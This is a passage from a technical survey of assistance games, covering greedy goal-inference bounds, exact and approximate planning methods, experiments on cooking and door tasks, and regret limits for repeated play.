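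If the user has only one acceptable action for each state and goal, the assistant's offer cannot change what she does. It therefore cannot change what the assistant learns or which state comes next, so the assistant has no reason to give up a likely bonus now for a better position later.

Worst-case regret is also easy to compute for such a user in a deterministic environment. Suppose she is walking down a corridor with eight rooms opening off it one after another. The assistant can keep offering to open the next door along the corridor. She rejects an offer only when she turns off, and the assistant then knows where she is going, so the worst-case regret is 1. If the eight rooms instead lie at the ends of a path that forks three times, some user can reject three offers. The algorithm works backwards from the ends of such a map, giving each fork the highest number among its branches, plus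 one if two branches tie for the highest.

### The greedy rule and its bound

The greedy rule keeps a set C of the goals that are still consistent with everything the user has done. It then offers the action that is acceptable for the largest share of C, weighting each goal by its prior probability P(g). If G(s, a) is the set of goals for which action a is acceptable in state s, the rule chooses the a that maximises

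P(C ∩ G(s, a)).

This policy is myopic because it selects offers only by how likely they are to succeed now. Even so, Fern and Tadepalli proved that its expected regret is at most the entropy of the prior.

Let M be the total prior probability of the goals in C, and let p be the total prior probability of the goals in C for which the offered action is acceptable. Suppose the user rejects the offer and takes another action. She would have accepted if the offered action suited her goal, so her rejection rules out every goal it suits, and the remaining goals have total probability at most M − p. The action she took must also be acceptable for every remaining goal. The total probability of these goals is at most p, because otherwise the rule would have offered that action instead. The remaining probability is therefore at most the smaller of p and M − p, which is at most M/2.

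Each rejection thus at least halves the probability of the consistent goals. After n rejections it is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The user's true goal g is always among them, so P(g) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, and n can be at most log₂(1/P(g)). Averaging over the goals gives

expected regret ≤ Σ P(g) log₂(1/P(g)),

and the right-hand side is the entropy of the prior in bits.

When the user's goal is one of eight equally likely dishes, the entropy is 3, so she rejects at most three offers. Suppose the assistant first offers flour, which suits five of the eight dishes, and she takes the eggs instead, leaving three dishes. If it then offers something that suits two of those and she declines again, one dish is left. If one dish has probability 0.65 and the other seven have 0.05 each, the entropy falls to about 1.9.

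The bound does not depend on the length of the task, the number of states, or the randomness of the environment. The assistant loses at most three bonuses, whether ten or a thousand are available.

No assistant can do much better in every game. On the path with three forks, if all eight rooms are equally likely, any offer at a fork has a 50% chance of rejection. Every assistant therefore averages at least 1.5 rejections, half the bound of 3. Fern and colleagues left open whether the true worst case is closer to 1.5 or to 3.

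The rule can also work with the wrong prior. If the assistant uses Q while the true distribution is P, the bound on rejections becomes the entropy of P plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q). This divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and grows as Q gives less probability to goals that occur under P. Suppose the assistant gives one goal probability 0.93 and seven others 0.01 each, when all eight are equally likely. The bound rises from 3 to about 5.8. An assistant that treats all eight goals as equally likely has a bound of three rejections whatever the true distribution is, but one that gives a possible goal probability zero has no guarantee.

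The proof also assumes that the user accepts every offer that suits her. If she absent-mindedly walks past a useful open door, the assistant permanently removes her true goal from C, and the bound no longer holds.

### Doors, recipes and folders

Fern and colleagues used a more forgiving rule in their experiments. The assistant kept a full belief over the goals and updated it by Bayes' rule. Its human model assumed that people mostly choose actions close to the best ones, and the assistant could refine this model as it watched a person. It valued each action a in state s at

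Σ b(g) Q_g(s, a),

where b(g) is the current belief in goal g and Q_g(s, a) is the expected reward of taking a and then acting optimally with g known. This formula treats all doubt about the goal as if it will be gone after one step, so it gives no credit for learning. One version estimated the Q_g by rollouts, simulating one action by the assistant and then letting a model of the user finish the task alone.

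Twelve computer science graduate students tested the assistants in two games. In the first, they moved around a grid of 49 squares to fetch an item such as wood, food or gold, and had to open a door to leave each square. The assistant could open one door before each move. In the second, they cooked one of eight recipes with ingredients from two closed shelves. The assistant could open shelves and fetch, mix and heat ingredients, and it could take several steps at a time. Savings are relative to the fewest actions the tasks would have taken without help.

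The researchers also added look-ahead search, in which the assistant samples possible continuations before it chooses. They tested this only on simulated users trained on the students' recorded moves.

| Assistant | Doors: actions saved | Recipes: actions saved |
|---|---|---|
| Students, with rollouts | 55% | 63.6% |
| Students, without rollouts | 51% | 53.7% |
| Simulated users, rollouts only | 54.3% (0.03 s per action) | 63.8% (0.01 s) |
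| Simulated users, deepest search | 62.3% (2.61 s per action) | 64.5% (1.0 s) |

In the door game, opening doors at random would save 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would save 78%, not 100%, because the user always opened the first door herself. The myopic rule therefore achieved slightly more than half of the possible improvement over random help. Deeper search added eight percentage points but took more than 80 times as much computing time. The simulation probably overstated this gain, because the search sampled from the same policy that generated the users' moves. In the recipe game, deeper search added almost nothing, and the version without rollouts did worse because it tended to wait until it was nearly certain of the recipe.

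The third test used 810 recorded requests to open or save files among 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders at a time, and a simulated user accepted a suggestion whenever it shortened her path. An earlier program by Bao and colleagues predicted only once per request and considered only folders the user had already visited and their parents. With that program, she needed 1.37 clicks per request. The new assistant revised its suggestions after each click and gave every folder some probability, which cut this to 1.23. The first change alone cut it to 1.34, and the second alone to 1.32. With the standard Windows suggestion, she needed about 2.6.

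These results support the myopic rule when the user's ordinary actions reveal her goal. They do not show whether an assistant following the rule would ask useful questions, because none of the assistants tested could ask any. Fern and colleagues expected that a little look-ahead would be enough to handle questions.

### When unhelpful help has a price

In a helper-action MDP, the user's response to each offer shows whether the offered action suits her goal, and a rejection loses only the bonus that the offer would have earned if accepted. A helper can therefore learn quickly even if it follows a rule that puts no value on information.

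The bound extends to modest changes in the rewards. Fern and colleagues note that if bonuses differ in size, the bound only needs to be multiplied by the largest one. If each rejected offer carries a fixed penalty c and the user behaves as before, the number of rejections stays the same, so the expected loss is at most (1 + c) times the entropy.

With eight equally likely goals and a penalty of 5, that is a loss of up to 18. This hardly matters over a thousand steps. But over ten steps, seven accepted offers and three rejected ones add up to 7 − 15 = −8, and the user would have been better off without an assistant. An offer that she accepts with probability p now has an expected immediate reward of p − 5(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 5/6. A myopic assistant cannot weigh what it would learn from an offer against the annoyance, as a good assistant must. Fern and Tadepalli list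 Microsoft's "infamous Paperclip" among the assistants that suit their model, because the user had the final say. But its interruptions annoyed many people, so its unwanted offers were not harmless.

If a wrong action does real damage, no bound based on entropy is possible. In the kitchen where the human always starts with the onion, she wants soup with probability 0.6. Preparing the right dish gives a reward of 3, and suppose that preparing the wrong one now gives a reward of −10. Guessing soup has an expected reward of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2, so the robot's best response is to wait, which loses 3 compared with a robot that knows the goal. If the same choice comes up a hundred times and the human never reveals what she wants, even the best possible assistant loses 300, because it has no harmless way to find out, while the entropy of the prior is still only 0.97 bits.

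The recipe game was closer to this situation than the door game, since the user could not ignore what the assistant did. However, the researchers did not let the assistant pour ingredients into the bowl, because nobody could undo that. If the assistant fetched the wrong ingredient, it only had to go back on the shelf. The myopic rule did well in this game partly because of this restriction.

### Few goals in a large world

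Other conditions make planning easier without any assumption about the penalty for helping. In *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* (2007), Hsu, Lee and Rong wanted to explain why some programs could solve POMDPs with hundreds of states in seconds. One of their examples is Tag, a game with 870 states in which a robot searches a 29-cell grid for a moving target. Researchers had considered it a serious challenge, but two years later one of these programs solved it approximately in under a minute.

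Hsu and colleagues' explanation uses the covering number of the beliefs the planner could reach, which is the smallest number of balls of radius δ that together contain all of those beliefs. Two beliefs in the same small ball have nearly the same value, so a planner can compute the value of one and reuse it for the other. They proved that an approximate solution can be computed in time polynomial in the covering number.

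Seeing part of the state reduces this number enormously. If the assistant sees the state of the world and only the goal is hidden, their bound on the covering number is

|S| · (|G|/δ)^|G|.

With 100 states, eight goals and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. If the state were hidden too, the bound would have more than 3,000 digits. For a fixed number of goals, discount factor and accuracy, the time needed to find an approximate solution therefore grows only polynomially with the number of states. This is consistent with the PSPACE-hardness result, because the formula game has one goal per clause, so the number of goals grows with the length of the formula.

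A user who reveals a lot about their goal also makes planning easier. If the assistant's belief never included more than two of the eight goals at once, the same kind of count would give about 1.1 million instead of 1.7 × 10¹⁷. *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports that the covering number predicted difficulty far better than the number of states did on several small benchmark problems.

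These guarantees depend on all the beliefs the assistant could reach, including those that follow from poor actions. Hsu and colleagues proved that approximation is NP-hard under the weaker condition that the beliefs reached by an optimal policy are few. It becomes easy again if someone supplies a suitable sample of these beliefs, so Hsu and colleagues recommend that practical programs concentrate on guessing where these beliefs lie.

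## An exact method that computes the human's best reply

An assistant that follows the greedy rule takes the user's behaviour as given. In 2018, Malik and colleagues returned to the joint problem of finding the best pair of policies, one for each player. In the reduction by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the planner picks a decision rule for the human at every step, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. Malik and colleagues found that the planner need not search these rules. The human knows her goal and sees everything the robot sees, so once the planner has fixed the robot's response to each of her possible actions, it can compute her best action directly.

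### Conditional plans and α-vectors

A conditional plan consists of the robot's action now and, for each action the human might take, another plan to follow from there. The paper's running example is a cooking game with bread, meat and tomatoes. One plan is for the robot to prepare meat now, then bread if the human prepared bread, tomatoes if she prepared tomatoes, and nothing if she also prepared meat.

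Each plan has an α-vector, which lists the plan's expected total reward from each state. A state here combines the state of the world with the human's goal. To find a plan's value at a given belief, the planner multiplies each entry by the probability of that state and adds up the results.

In the kitchen game with soup and salad, the human moves first, so a plan for the robot is just a reply to each of her three moves. Here is one such plan, with the total reward that each of her moves would bring:

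| Human's move | Robot's reply | Total if soup | Total if salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chops the onion | Heats the pot | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Fetches the stock | Waits | 1 | −1 |
| Washes the lettuce | Makes the dressing | −1 − 3 = −4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

The human does best with the onion if they want soup and with the lettuce if they want salad, so the plan's α-vector is (5, 4). If the probability of soup is 0.6, the plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6, the same optimum as before.

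The robot has 3³ = 27 plans, and the planner repeats this calculation for each. The plan of heating the pot whatever she does has the α-vector (5, −1), which the planner can discard because (5, 4) is at least as good for both meals. The opposite convention, in which the onion means salad and the stock means soup, has the α-vector (4, 5) and is the better choice when soup is the less likely meal. Every other plan has an α-vector that either (5, 4) or (4, 5) matches or beats in both entries.

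In longer games, the planner uses value iteration. It starts at the last step and works backwards, building longer plans out of the shorter ones that it has kept. If σ is the plan that starts with the robot's action aᴿ and continues with the plan v(aᴴ) after the human's action aᴴ, the modified update is

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max_{aᴴ} Σ_{s′} T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) α_{v(aᴴ)}(s′).

R(s) is the immediate reward, and the sum is the expected value of what follows if she takes action aᴴ. The ordinary update for a POMDP averages over the possible next observations, using probabilities the planner knows in advance. Here the observations are her actions, and the maximum picks the action that a rational human would choose in state s.

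### Why the shortcut is exact

Let Q(θ, a) be the value of the human's action a when her goal is θ and the robot follows a given plan. For any belief b,

max_δ Σ_θ b(θ) Q(θ, δ(θ)) = Σ_θ b(θ) max_a Q(θ, a).

The left side is a maximum over whole decision rules δ, while the right side takes the maximum over actions for each goal separately. They are equal because each entry in a decision rule affects the reward for only one goal. With three human actions and six goals, the planner compares 18 numbers instead of 729 rules.

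This would not work if the robot's replies were not already fixed. Changing what the human does when she wants soup would change what the robot infers from an onion, which would change the outcome when she wants salad. The planner also does not get stuck at the pair of kitchen policies that earns only 2.6, because it computes her best reply to every plan the robot could follow.

Malik and colleagues prove that value iteration with this update finds an optimal policy for any assistance game (Theorem 1) and that the update reduces the time and memory needed for each step by a factor of about |Aᴴ|^|Θ| (Theorem 2). In the earlier example, the planner now chooses among the robot's four actions instead of 2,916 joint actions.

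The theorems are consistent with the NP-hardness of the joint problem. In the game where the human presses one of k buttons and the robot then cooks a dish, her best reply is easy to compute once the robot has assigned a dish to each button, but choosing the assignment is difficult. With 20 dishes and ten buttons there are about ten trillion assignments, and the update does not reduce that number.

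The same idea works for larger teams if the players form a chain in which each one knows everything the previous one knows. For example, each self-driving vehicle in a line might pass all its data to the one behind. In *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) prove that a planner can then choose one player's action at a time, starting with the player who knows least, without losing optimality. As with two players, each step then takes exponentially less computation.

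### A human who makes mistakes

The maximum assumes that the human always chooses her best action. If she sometimes errs, the planner can replace it with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_{aᴴ} π(aᴴ | Q) Σ_{s′} T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) α_{v(aᴴ)}(s′).

The planner needs the human's response distribution π, which may depend on the values Q of all her actions. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality. In the kitchen plan above, a human with β = 1 makes the intended move at least 98% of the time, and the plan is worth 4.53. At β = 0.2 she makes it about 60% of the time, and the same plan is worth about 2.5.

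Theorem 1 covers only the rational human, and its proof does not carry over to the noisy one. Suppose β = 1. If the robot heats the pot after the stock instead of waiting, the pair's expected reward falls from 4.53 to 4.42, even though a human who fetches the stock probably wants soup. The stock is now worth 4 to her when she wants soup, almost as much as the onion, so she fetches it 27% of the time instead of 2%. At any belief, heating the pot or making the dressing is worth at least as much as waiting, so value iteration would discard waiting at the start and miss the better plan.

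Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had already solved small games with a Boltzmann human who takes the robot's learning into account. Their method tracks how the robot's belief changes after each of the human's actions. That change depends on how likely she is to take the action given each goal, which depends on the action's value, which in turn depends on the robot's new belief. The algorithm therefore has to find beliefs and values that are consistent with each other at each step. Malik and colleagues avoid this circular dependence because a conditional plan specifies the robot's replies directly.

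Fisac and colleagues approximately solved a game with two recipes using a grid of possible beliefs, and used a modified form of value iteration for games with four. At β = 5, the human and robot cooked the right one of four recipes 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the human acted as an expert who ignored what the robot was learning. At β = 1, where the human's choices were close to random, the success rates were 29% and 24%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledged that turning the game into a modified POMDP does not make it tractable in general.

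### Seconds instead of hours

Malik and colleagues timed both versions of exact value iteration on cooking games. At each step, each player could prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing, and both received a reward of 1 if they completed the human's recipe. With two ingredients, the times in seconds were:

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 395 | 0.11 |
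| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.22 |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 |

The computer had 16 GB of memory. With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times as fast. Its running time grew slowly with each extra recipe, because a new recipe adds entries to the α-vectors but gives the robot no new actions.

Extra ingredients are much harder to handle. With three ingredients, the standard version had not finished after two hours, and the modified version took five seconds. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, give a formula that helps explain this growth. If the planner has kept |Γ| shorter plans, one exact step can produce as many as

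|A| · |Γ|^|Z|

new ones, where |A| is the number of actions and |Z| the number of observations. In the cooking game, each ingredient adds an action for the robot and also an observation, because the robot observes what the human does. If the planner has kept 100 plans, going from two ingredients to three raises the limit from 3 million new plans to 400 million. The modified update shrinks |A| but leaves the exponent alone.

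### Sampling beliefs

Point-based value iteration avoids this growth by planning for a limited set B of beliefs. At each step it keeps only the best α-vector for each belief in B, so it never keeps more plans than there are beliefs in B. For any other belief, it uses whichever of these plans has the highest value at that belief.

Malik and colleagues combined this method with their update and proved that its error is at most

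(R_max − R_min) ε_B / (1 − γ)².

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards for one step. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and ε_B is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest one in B. Pineau and colleagues had proved the same bound for ordinary POMDPs. A plan that is best at one belief loses at most (R_max − R_min)ε_B/(1 − γ) at a nearby one in a single step. The planner reuses its approximate values at every earlier step, so these errors add up and produce the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

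The bound is often too loose to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, it equals 400ε_B, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require every reachable belief to be within 0.00025 of a sampled one. This is easier to achieve when the human is perfectly rational, because her actions can only rule goals out. With four equally likely recipes, the robot can reach at most 15 beliefs about which one she wants. If B contains them all for every state of the ingredients, the bound is zero.

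In practice, an hour of computing was enough for both the standard and modified versions to reach the maximum value of 0.9025 with three and four ingredients. With five, the standard version scored 0, while the modified version reached the maximum with up to seven. Both versions did worse with more recipes. With four recipes, the modified version reached 0.68 and the standard one 0.45.

### Searching by simulation

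The other approximate method, an adaptation of a tree search called POMCP, handles larger games by simulating play many times. Each simulation draws a goal from the robot's belief and plays the game forward, and the method tracks the average reward that follows each action. It gradually simulates promising actions more often but still tries the others occasionally.

In the version by Malik and colleagues, the search also keeps a running estimate of the value of each human action for each goal, and the simulated human chooses according to these estimates. At first the estimates are poor, so the robot plans for a human who behaves erratically. With enough exploration, the estimates converge to the true values, and the bias in the value of a position visited N times shrinks in proportion to log(N)/N. This guarantee holds only in the limit and does not bound the error for the number of simulations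 a robot has time to run.

In a game with four ingredients and four recipes, the adapted search reached an average value of 0.631 with 30,000 simulations. Standard POMCP reached 0.429, and FV-POMCP, a search designed for teams whose members can observe each other's behaviour, reached 0.511. The reported spreads around these averages were 0.12 to 0.22, so this comparison alone is not strong evidence. The difference was clearer in larger games with two recipes and six or seven ingredients, which only the adapted search solved within 30,000 simulations.

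Malik and colleagues also tested a game in which a human and a Mars rover collect rocks, and only the human knows which types are valuable. When the rover could take more than one step in a turn, the other two searches ran out of memory almost immediately. The adapted search solved the game within two hours on a grid of 25 squares with four rocks and two steps per turn for each player.

### Waiting as a signal

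By solving these games, Malik and colleagues could see what optimal players do. In one example, the human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one unit each of bread and meat, and two of tomatoes). The robot starts by preparing meat.

A human who acts as if she were alone is equally likely to start soup with any of its three ingredients, and a sandwich with either bread or meat. When the two meals are equally likely, she has only a one in six chance of starting with tomatoes, which would show the robot that she wants soup. Otherwise, the robot's belief that she wants a sandwich rises only to 0.6, and the robot may prepare the wrong thing.

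In the optimal solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. The robot knows that she would have prepared tomatoes for soup, so when she waits, it infers that she wants a sandwich. The two players can prepare four units in two turns. Soup needs all four, but a sandwich needs only three, so she has time to wait once. In the next turn, they each prepare bread to finish the sandwich.

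Bread would have signaled a sandwich just as well, as long as the robot knew that the human never starts with bread when she wants soup. The players therefore need to agree on a convention here too. In an example by Fisac and colleagues, the robot believes that the human wants salad, and she shows that she wants soup by waiting instead of adding spinach. A robot that relies on such signals would also read meaning into a pause by someone who was just distracted.

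### How much depends on the human teaching

Malik and colleagues then simulated what happens when the human does not behave as the robot expects. They used three ingredients and four recipes. The human either taught, by following her half of the optimal solution, or acted as if she were alone. In each case she either chose perfectly or made Boltzmann errors. They trained four robots, one for each kind of human. The table shows how often each human-robot pair prepared the right recipe.

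| Actual human | Robot expects teaching, no errors | Robot expects teaching with errors | Robot expects no teaching, no errors | Robot expects no teaching, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, with errors | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Does not teach, no errors | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Does not teach, with errors | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

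Averaged over the four robots, a human who taught succeeded more than 90% of the time, even if she made errors. A human who did not teach succeeded about 70% of the time without errors and about 40% with them. The robot's expectations about the human mattered much less. Even the robot that expected her to act alone and make no errors succeeded every time when she taught without errors. Most of the benefit of the optimal solution in this game therefore came from the human's behavior, which a designer cannot program.

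Whether people teach this way is a separate question. Malik and colleagues ran what they called a "very preliminary" pilot with 12 people aged 18 to 25, ten of whom had a technical background. Each person cooked with two virtual robots on a screen, once for each number of recipes from two to five, and had two turns to finish the meal. One robot was designed on the assumption that the person would teach it, the other on the assumption that the person would act as if alone, and participants knew which was which.

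Over all the games, the robot that expected teaching was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It did clearly better with five recipes, but that result comes from 12 attempts with each robot, and there was no real difference with two, three or four recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, though its description as a "student" may have influenced them. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One said she had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible, which is a form of teaching, but this is unusually easy in a game of two turns.

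*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) later found that expecting teaching is the riskier assumption. It compares a literal robot, which assumes that the human simply pursues her goal, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that she is teaching the literal robot. The paper proves that, in any game with a shared payoff, a literal robot with a teaching human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The teaching human adapts to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal human would. A literal human can do no better with any other robot, because the literal robot is the best response to her.

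They also tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people, who moved around a grid in which tiles of three colours could each be safe or carry a penalty. Some knew that a learner would see their path and that they would earn a bonus if the learner did well. Even from these people, the literal robot inferred the rewards at least as accurately as the robot that expected teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 70% of these people fitted the model of a teacher better than that of a literal human. In simulations, this mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching to 90%, which explains only part of its poor performance with real people.

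### The scale reached since 2018

The timings and games above date from 2018. One of the cooking games that Malik and colleagues solved had about ten billion states, but their experiments involved only a handful of recipes. Laidlaw and colleagues count this work among several small studies with around ten or fewer possible values of θ. By 2025, they had used a learned form of tree search to train an assistant for a building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They trained it to be a best response to a fixed model of the human, so they did not also have to find an optimal policy for her.

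## Repeated games: what an efficient learner can and cannot achieve

The planners of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Malik and colleagues compute both players' policies before play begins, so someone has to give each player its policy. Two players who meet many times could instead develop a convention as they play. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this repeated version of the assistance game and give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for it. They also prove a limit on how well any efficient algorithm can do. All their results are theorems, and they report no experiments.

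### A new preference in every round

The game lasts T rounds. In each round, the human sees her preference θ and takes an action. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, then takes its own action. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. There are N possible preferences, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions.

In the earlier games, the preference θ stayed fixed and the assistant gradually narrowed it down. That is why Fern and Tadepalli's greedy rule has a regret bound that does not grow with the length of the task. Here θ can change every round, so the assistant never finishes identifying it. The players can instead learn a way of signalling, such as using an onion to mean soup.

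The benchmark is also different. It is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, meaning the pair that would have earned the most if the players had known the whole sequence of preferences in advance. If the human has fewer signals than preferences, even this pair may fail to satisfy some of them. The α-approximate assistance regret compares the players with a share α of what the best pair earns:

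R = α · max Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ rₜ.

The maximum is over all pairs of policies, and rₜ is the reward the players received in round t. If R grows more slowly than T, their average reward falls short of the share α of the benchmark by at most an amount that shrinks to zero. *Online Two-Stage Submodular Maximization* (2025) explains why researchers settle for a share when the underlying optimisation problem is NP-hard. An efficient learner whose average reward approached the full optimum would solve that problem in polynomial time.

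### Two buttons and three routines

A human policy picks one of M_H actions for each of N preferences, and an assistant policy picks one of M_A replies to each of the M_H actions. The number of pairs is therefore

M_H^N · M_A^(M_H).

With 20 preferences, ten human actions and 20 assistant actions, there are about 10³³ pairs of human and assistant strategies. Standard learning methods keep a running score for every pair. The number of rounds they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so learning would not take too many rounds, but no computer could store the scores.

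The shortcut used by Malik and colleagues leaves only the assistant's policies to search, but this example still has about ten trillion of them.

In a smaller game, the human has one of six equally likely preferences and can press one of two buttons. Pressing a button does not itself affect the reward. The robot then runs one of three routines, and the reward is 1 if that routine satisfies her preference and 0 otherwise.

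| Routine | Preferences it satisfies |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

There are 2⁶ × 3² = 576 pairs of policies. The best pair assigns A to one button and B to the other, which satisfies all six preferences. A greedy planner assigns one routine at a time, always choosing the one that satisfies the most additional preferences. It assigns C first, which satisfies four. For the second button, A would add only preference 1 and B would add only preference 6, so the planner ends with five.

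Routine A would have added three preferences at the start but adds only one after C. A function of sets is submodular if it has this property of diminishing returns, so that adding an item to a set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set inside it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that every assistance game of this kind has the property. They represent an assistant policy as a set S of pairs, each made up of a human action and the reply to it. For a given preference, the set is worth

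V_θ(S) = max r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), taken over the pairs (aᴴ, aᴿ) in S,

because the human will take whichever action leads to the best result. A new pair worth r adds r − V_θ(S) if that is positive and nothing otherwise, so it adds less when S is already good.

A set of pairs is a policy only if it gives the robot at most one reply to each human action. The allowed sets form a partition matroid, a rule that sorts items into groups and limits how many can be chosen from each. Here the pairs are grouped by human action, and the limit is one. Choosing a pair of policies is therefore submodular maximisation over a partition matroid, for which good approximation algorithms already existed.

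If the human's actions do not affect the reward, as with the buttons, the greedy planner is one of them. With k buttons, the best k routines together would close the whole gap between the current value and the optimum, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of it. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the gap remains. This limit rises toward 1/e (about 37%) as k grows, so the planner always gets at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the optimum. With two buttons the guarantee is 75%, and in the example the planner gets 83%. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) notes that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better share in general.

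The greedy planner can do worse when the human's actions matter in themselves. *Structured Robust Submodular Maximization* (Anari, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) gives its guarantee under a matroid constraint as only one half. Suppose the human opens either the fridge or the cupboard, and the robot can use only what she has opened. It can make soup from either, but salad only from the fridge. If soup is slightly more likely than salad and slightly better from the fridge, the greedy planner assigns the fridge to soup. That leaves only the cupboard for salad, which the robot can't make from it, so the robot satisfies the human only about half the time. Other algorithms reach 1 − 1/e under a matroid constraint too.

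### Learning the choice from experience

A learner also has to discover which preferences occur and how often. For this, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a method from *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (2023). The learner first works with fractional policies, in which the reply to a button might be half A and half C. The value of a fractional policy for a preference is the sum of the fractions that satisfy it, capped at 1. This function is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one, and standard methods can improve the policy round by round. When the players have to act, the algorithm draws one reply for each button, using the fractions as probabilities.

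The learner loses part of the optimum in this draw. Suppose each of k buttons has 1/k of a routine that satisfies some preference. The fractions add up to 1, but if the draws are independent, the chance that at least one button gets such a routine is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which again approaches 63% as k grows. On average, the draw never loses a larger share than this example does in the limit. If a single planner controlled both players, its regret against a 1 − 1/e share of the optimum would be at most of order M_H√(T log M_A).

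### Learning separately

The human can run this planner's algorithm herself, because she sees every preference, and then play her half of each policy pair. The assistant has to learn the other half from her actions and the rewards. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the total splits into two parts:

assistance regret ≤ central algorithm's regret + assistant's tracking regret,

plus a small term for the unlikely event that the algorithm changes policy too often. Tracking regret compares the assistant with a benchmark that may change its own policy a limited number of times. The relevant number is how often the central algorithm switches to a new pair of policies. After each switch the human's buttons may mean something different, and the assistant has to relearn them. A central algorithm that kept making tiny improvements could therefore do worse than one that changed its mind rarely.

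To limit the switches to roughly √T, the central algorithm tends to keep its current fractional policy unless the evidence has shifted enough. It also reuses the same random numbers in every round, so the same fractions always produce the same replies. The assistant runs a separate copy of a learning rule called Fixed-Share for each human action. Fixed-Share always keeps some weight on replies that have done badly recently, so it can return to them after a switch. The assistant needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it has received.

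With p switches, tracking regret grows like √(Tp). If p is about √T, total regret is of order T^(3/4), measured against 63% of the optimum. Average regret per round then shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

The players can reduce the regret to about √T if they agree in advance on a map from sequences of human actions to assistant policies and draw a random string of actions to serve as an alarm. When the central algorithm switches policies, the human plays the alarm, followed by the sequence for the assistant's new policy, so the assistant doesn't have to learn it by trial and error. In the two-button game over a million rounds, the alarm takes 40 presses and the policy takes another four. During those 44 rounds, the human must press the buttons in the prescribed order regardless of what she wants at the time.

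These rates guarantee little in short interactions. In the two-button game, if every unspecified constant in the bounds is 1, the T^(3/4) bound rules out an average reward of zero only after more than a billion rounds. The bound for players with a shared map does so after about four million. Actual performance could be much better, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds' dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

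They call the √T rate optimal up to logarithmic factors. Their proof uses a game in which the assistant has to guess the result of a slightly biased coin, and detecting a bias of ε takes about 1/ε² tosses. However, they measure regret against the full optimum. An assistant that guesses blindly in this game is right half the time, which is already more than 63% of the best possible score. The proof therefore does not rule out a faster rate when regret is measured against 63% of the optimum.

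The guarantee also requires the human to follow the algorithm, which means maintaining a fractional policy over all pairs of actions and sampling from a complicated distribution. Nobody could do this in their head. As with the coordinator in the 2016 reduction, the theorem applies to two programmed players, or to a person who lets a program choose their signals.

### Why 63% is the limit

The proof that no efficient learner can do better starts from maximum coverage, the problem that appeared earlier as choosing one dish for each of k buttons. Each dish corresponds to a set whose elements are the goals it satisfies. *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (Feige, 1998) implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where some k sets cover every element from instances where no k sets cover more than a fraction just above 1 − 1/e of the elements.

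Such an instance becomes an assistance game just as the dishes and buttons did, with equally likely preferences and rewards of 0 or 1. The best pair of policies earns a reward equal to the largest fraction that k sets can cover, so it is NP-hard to find a pair that guarantees more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible reward. Allowing random policies does not make the problem easier, because a program can quickly replace the assistant's random replies with fixed ones that are at least as good.

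If an efficient learner had low regret against some larger share, a program could run it on randomly drawn preferences for polynomially many rounds and compute the true value of each pair of policies it used. One of these pairs would probably score well above 63% if every element can be covered, and none could otherwise. By answering yes only when it finds such a pair, the program would never wrongly answer yes, and it would detect a true yes with at least a constant probability. RP is the class of questions that fast randomised algorithms can answer in this way, so RP would equal NP, which most researchers doubt.

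This obstacle differs from the hardness of planning over many steps, because each round contains only one exchange. It also depends on the number of signals. With three buttons and 20 routines, a computer can check all 8,000 assistant policies. If pressing a button doesn't affect the reward and there are at least as many buttons as routines, the players can give each routine its own button and satisfy every preference as well as the robot can.

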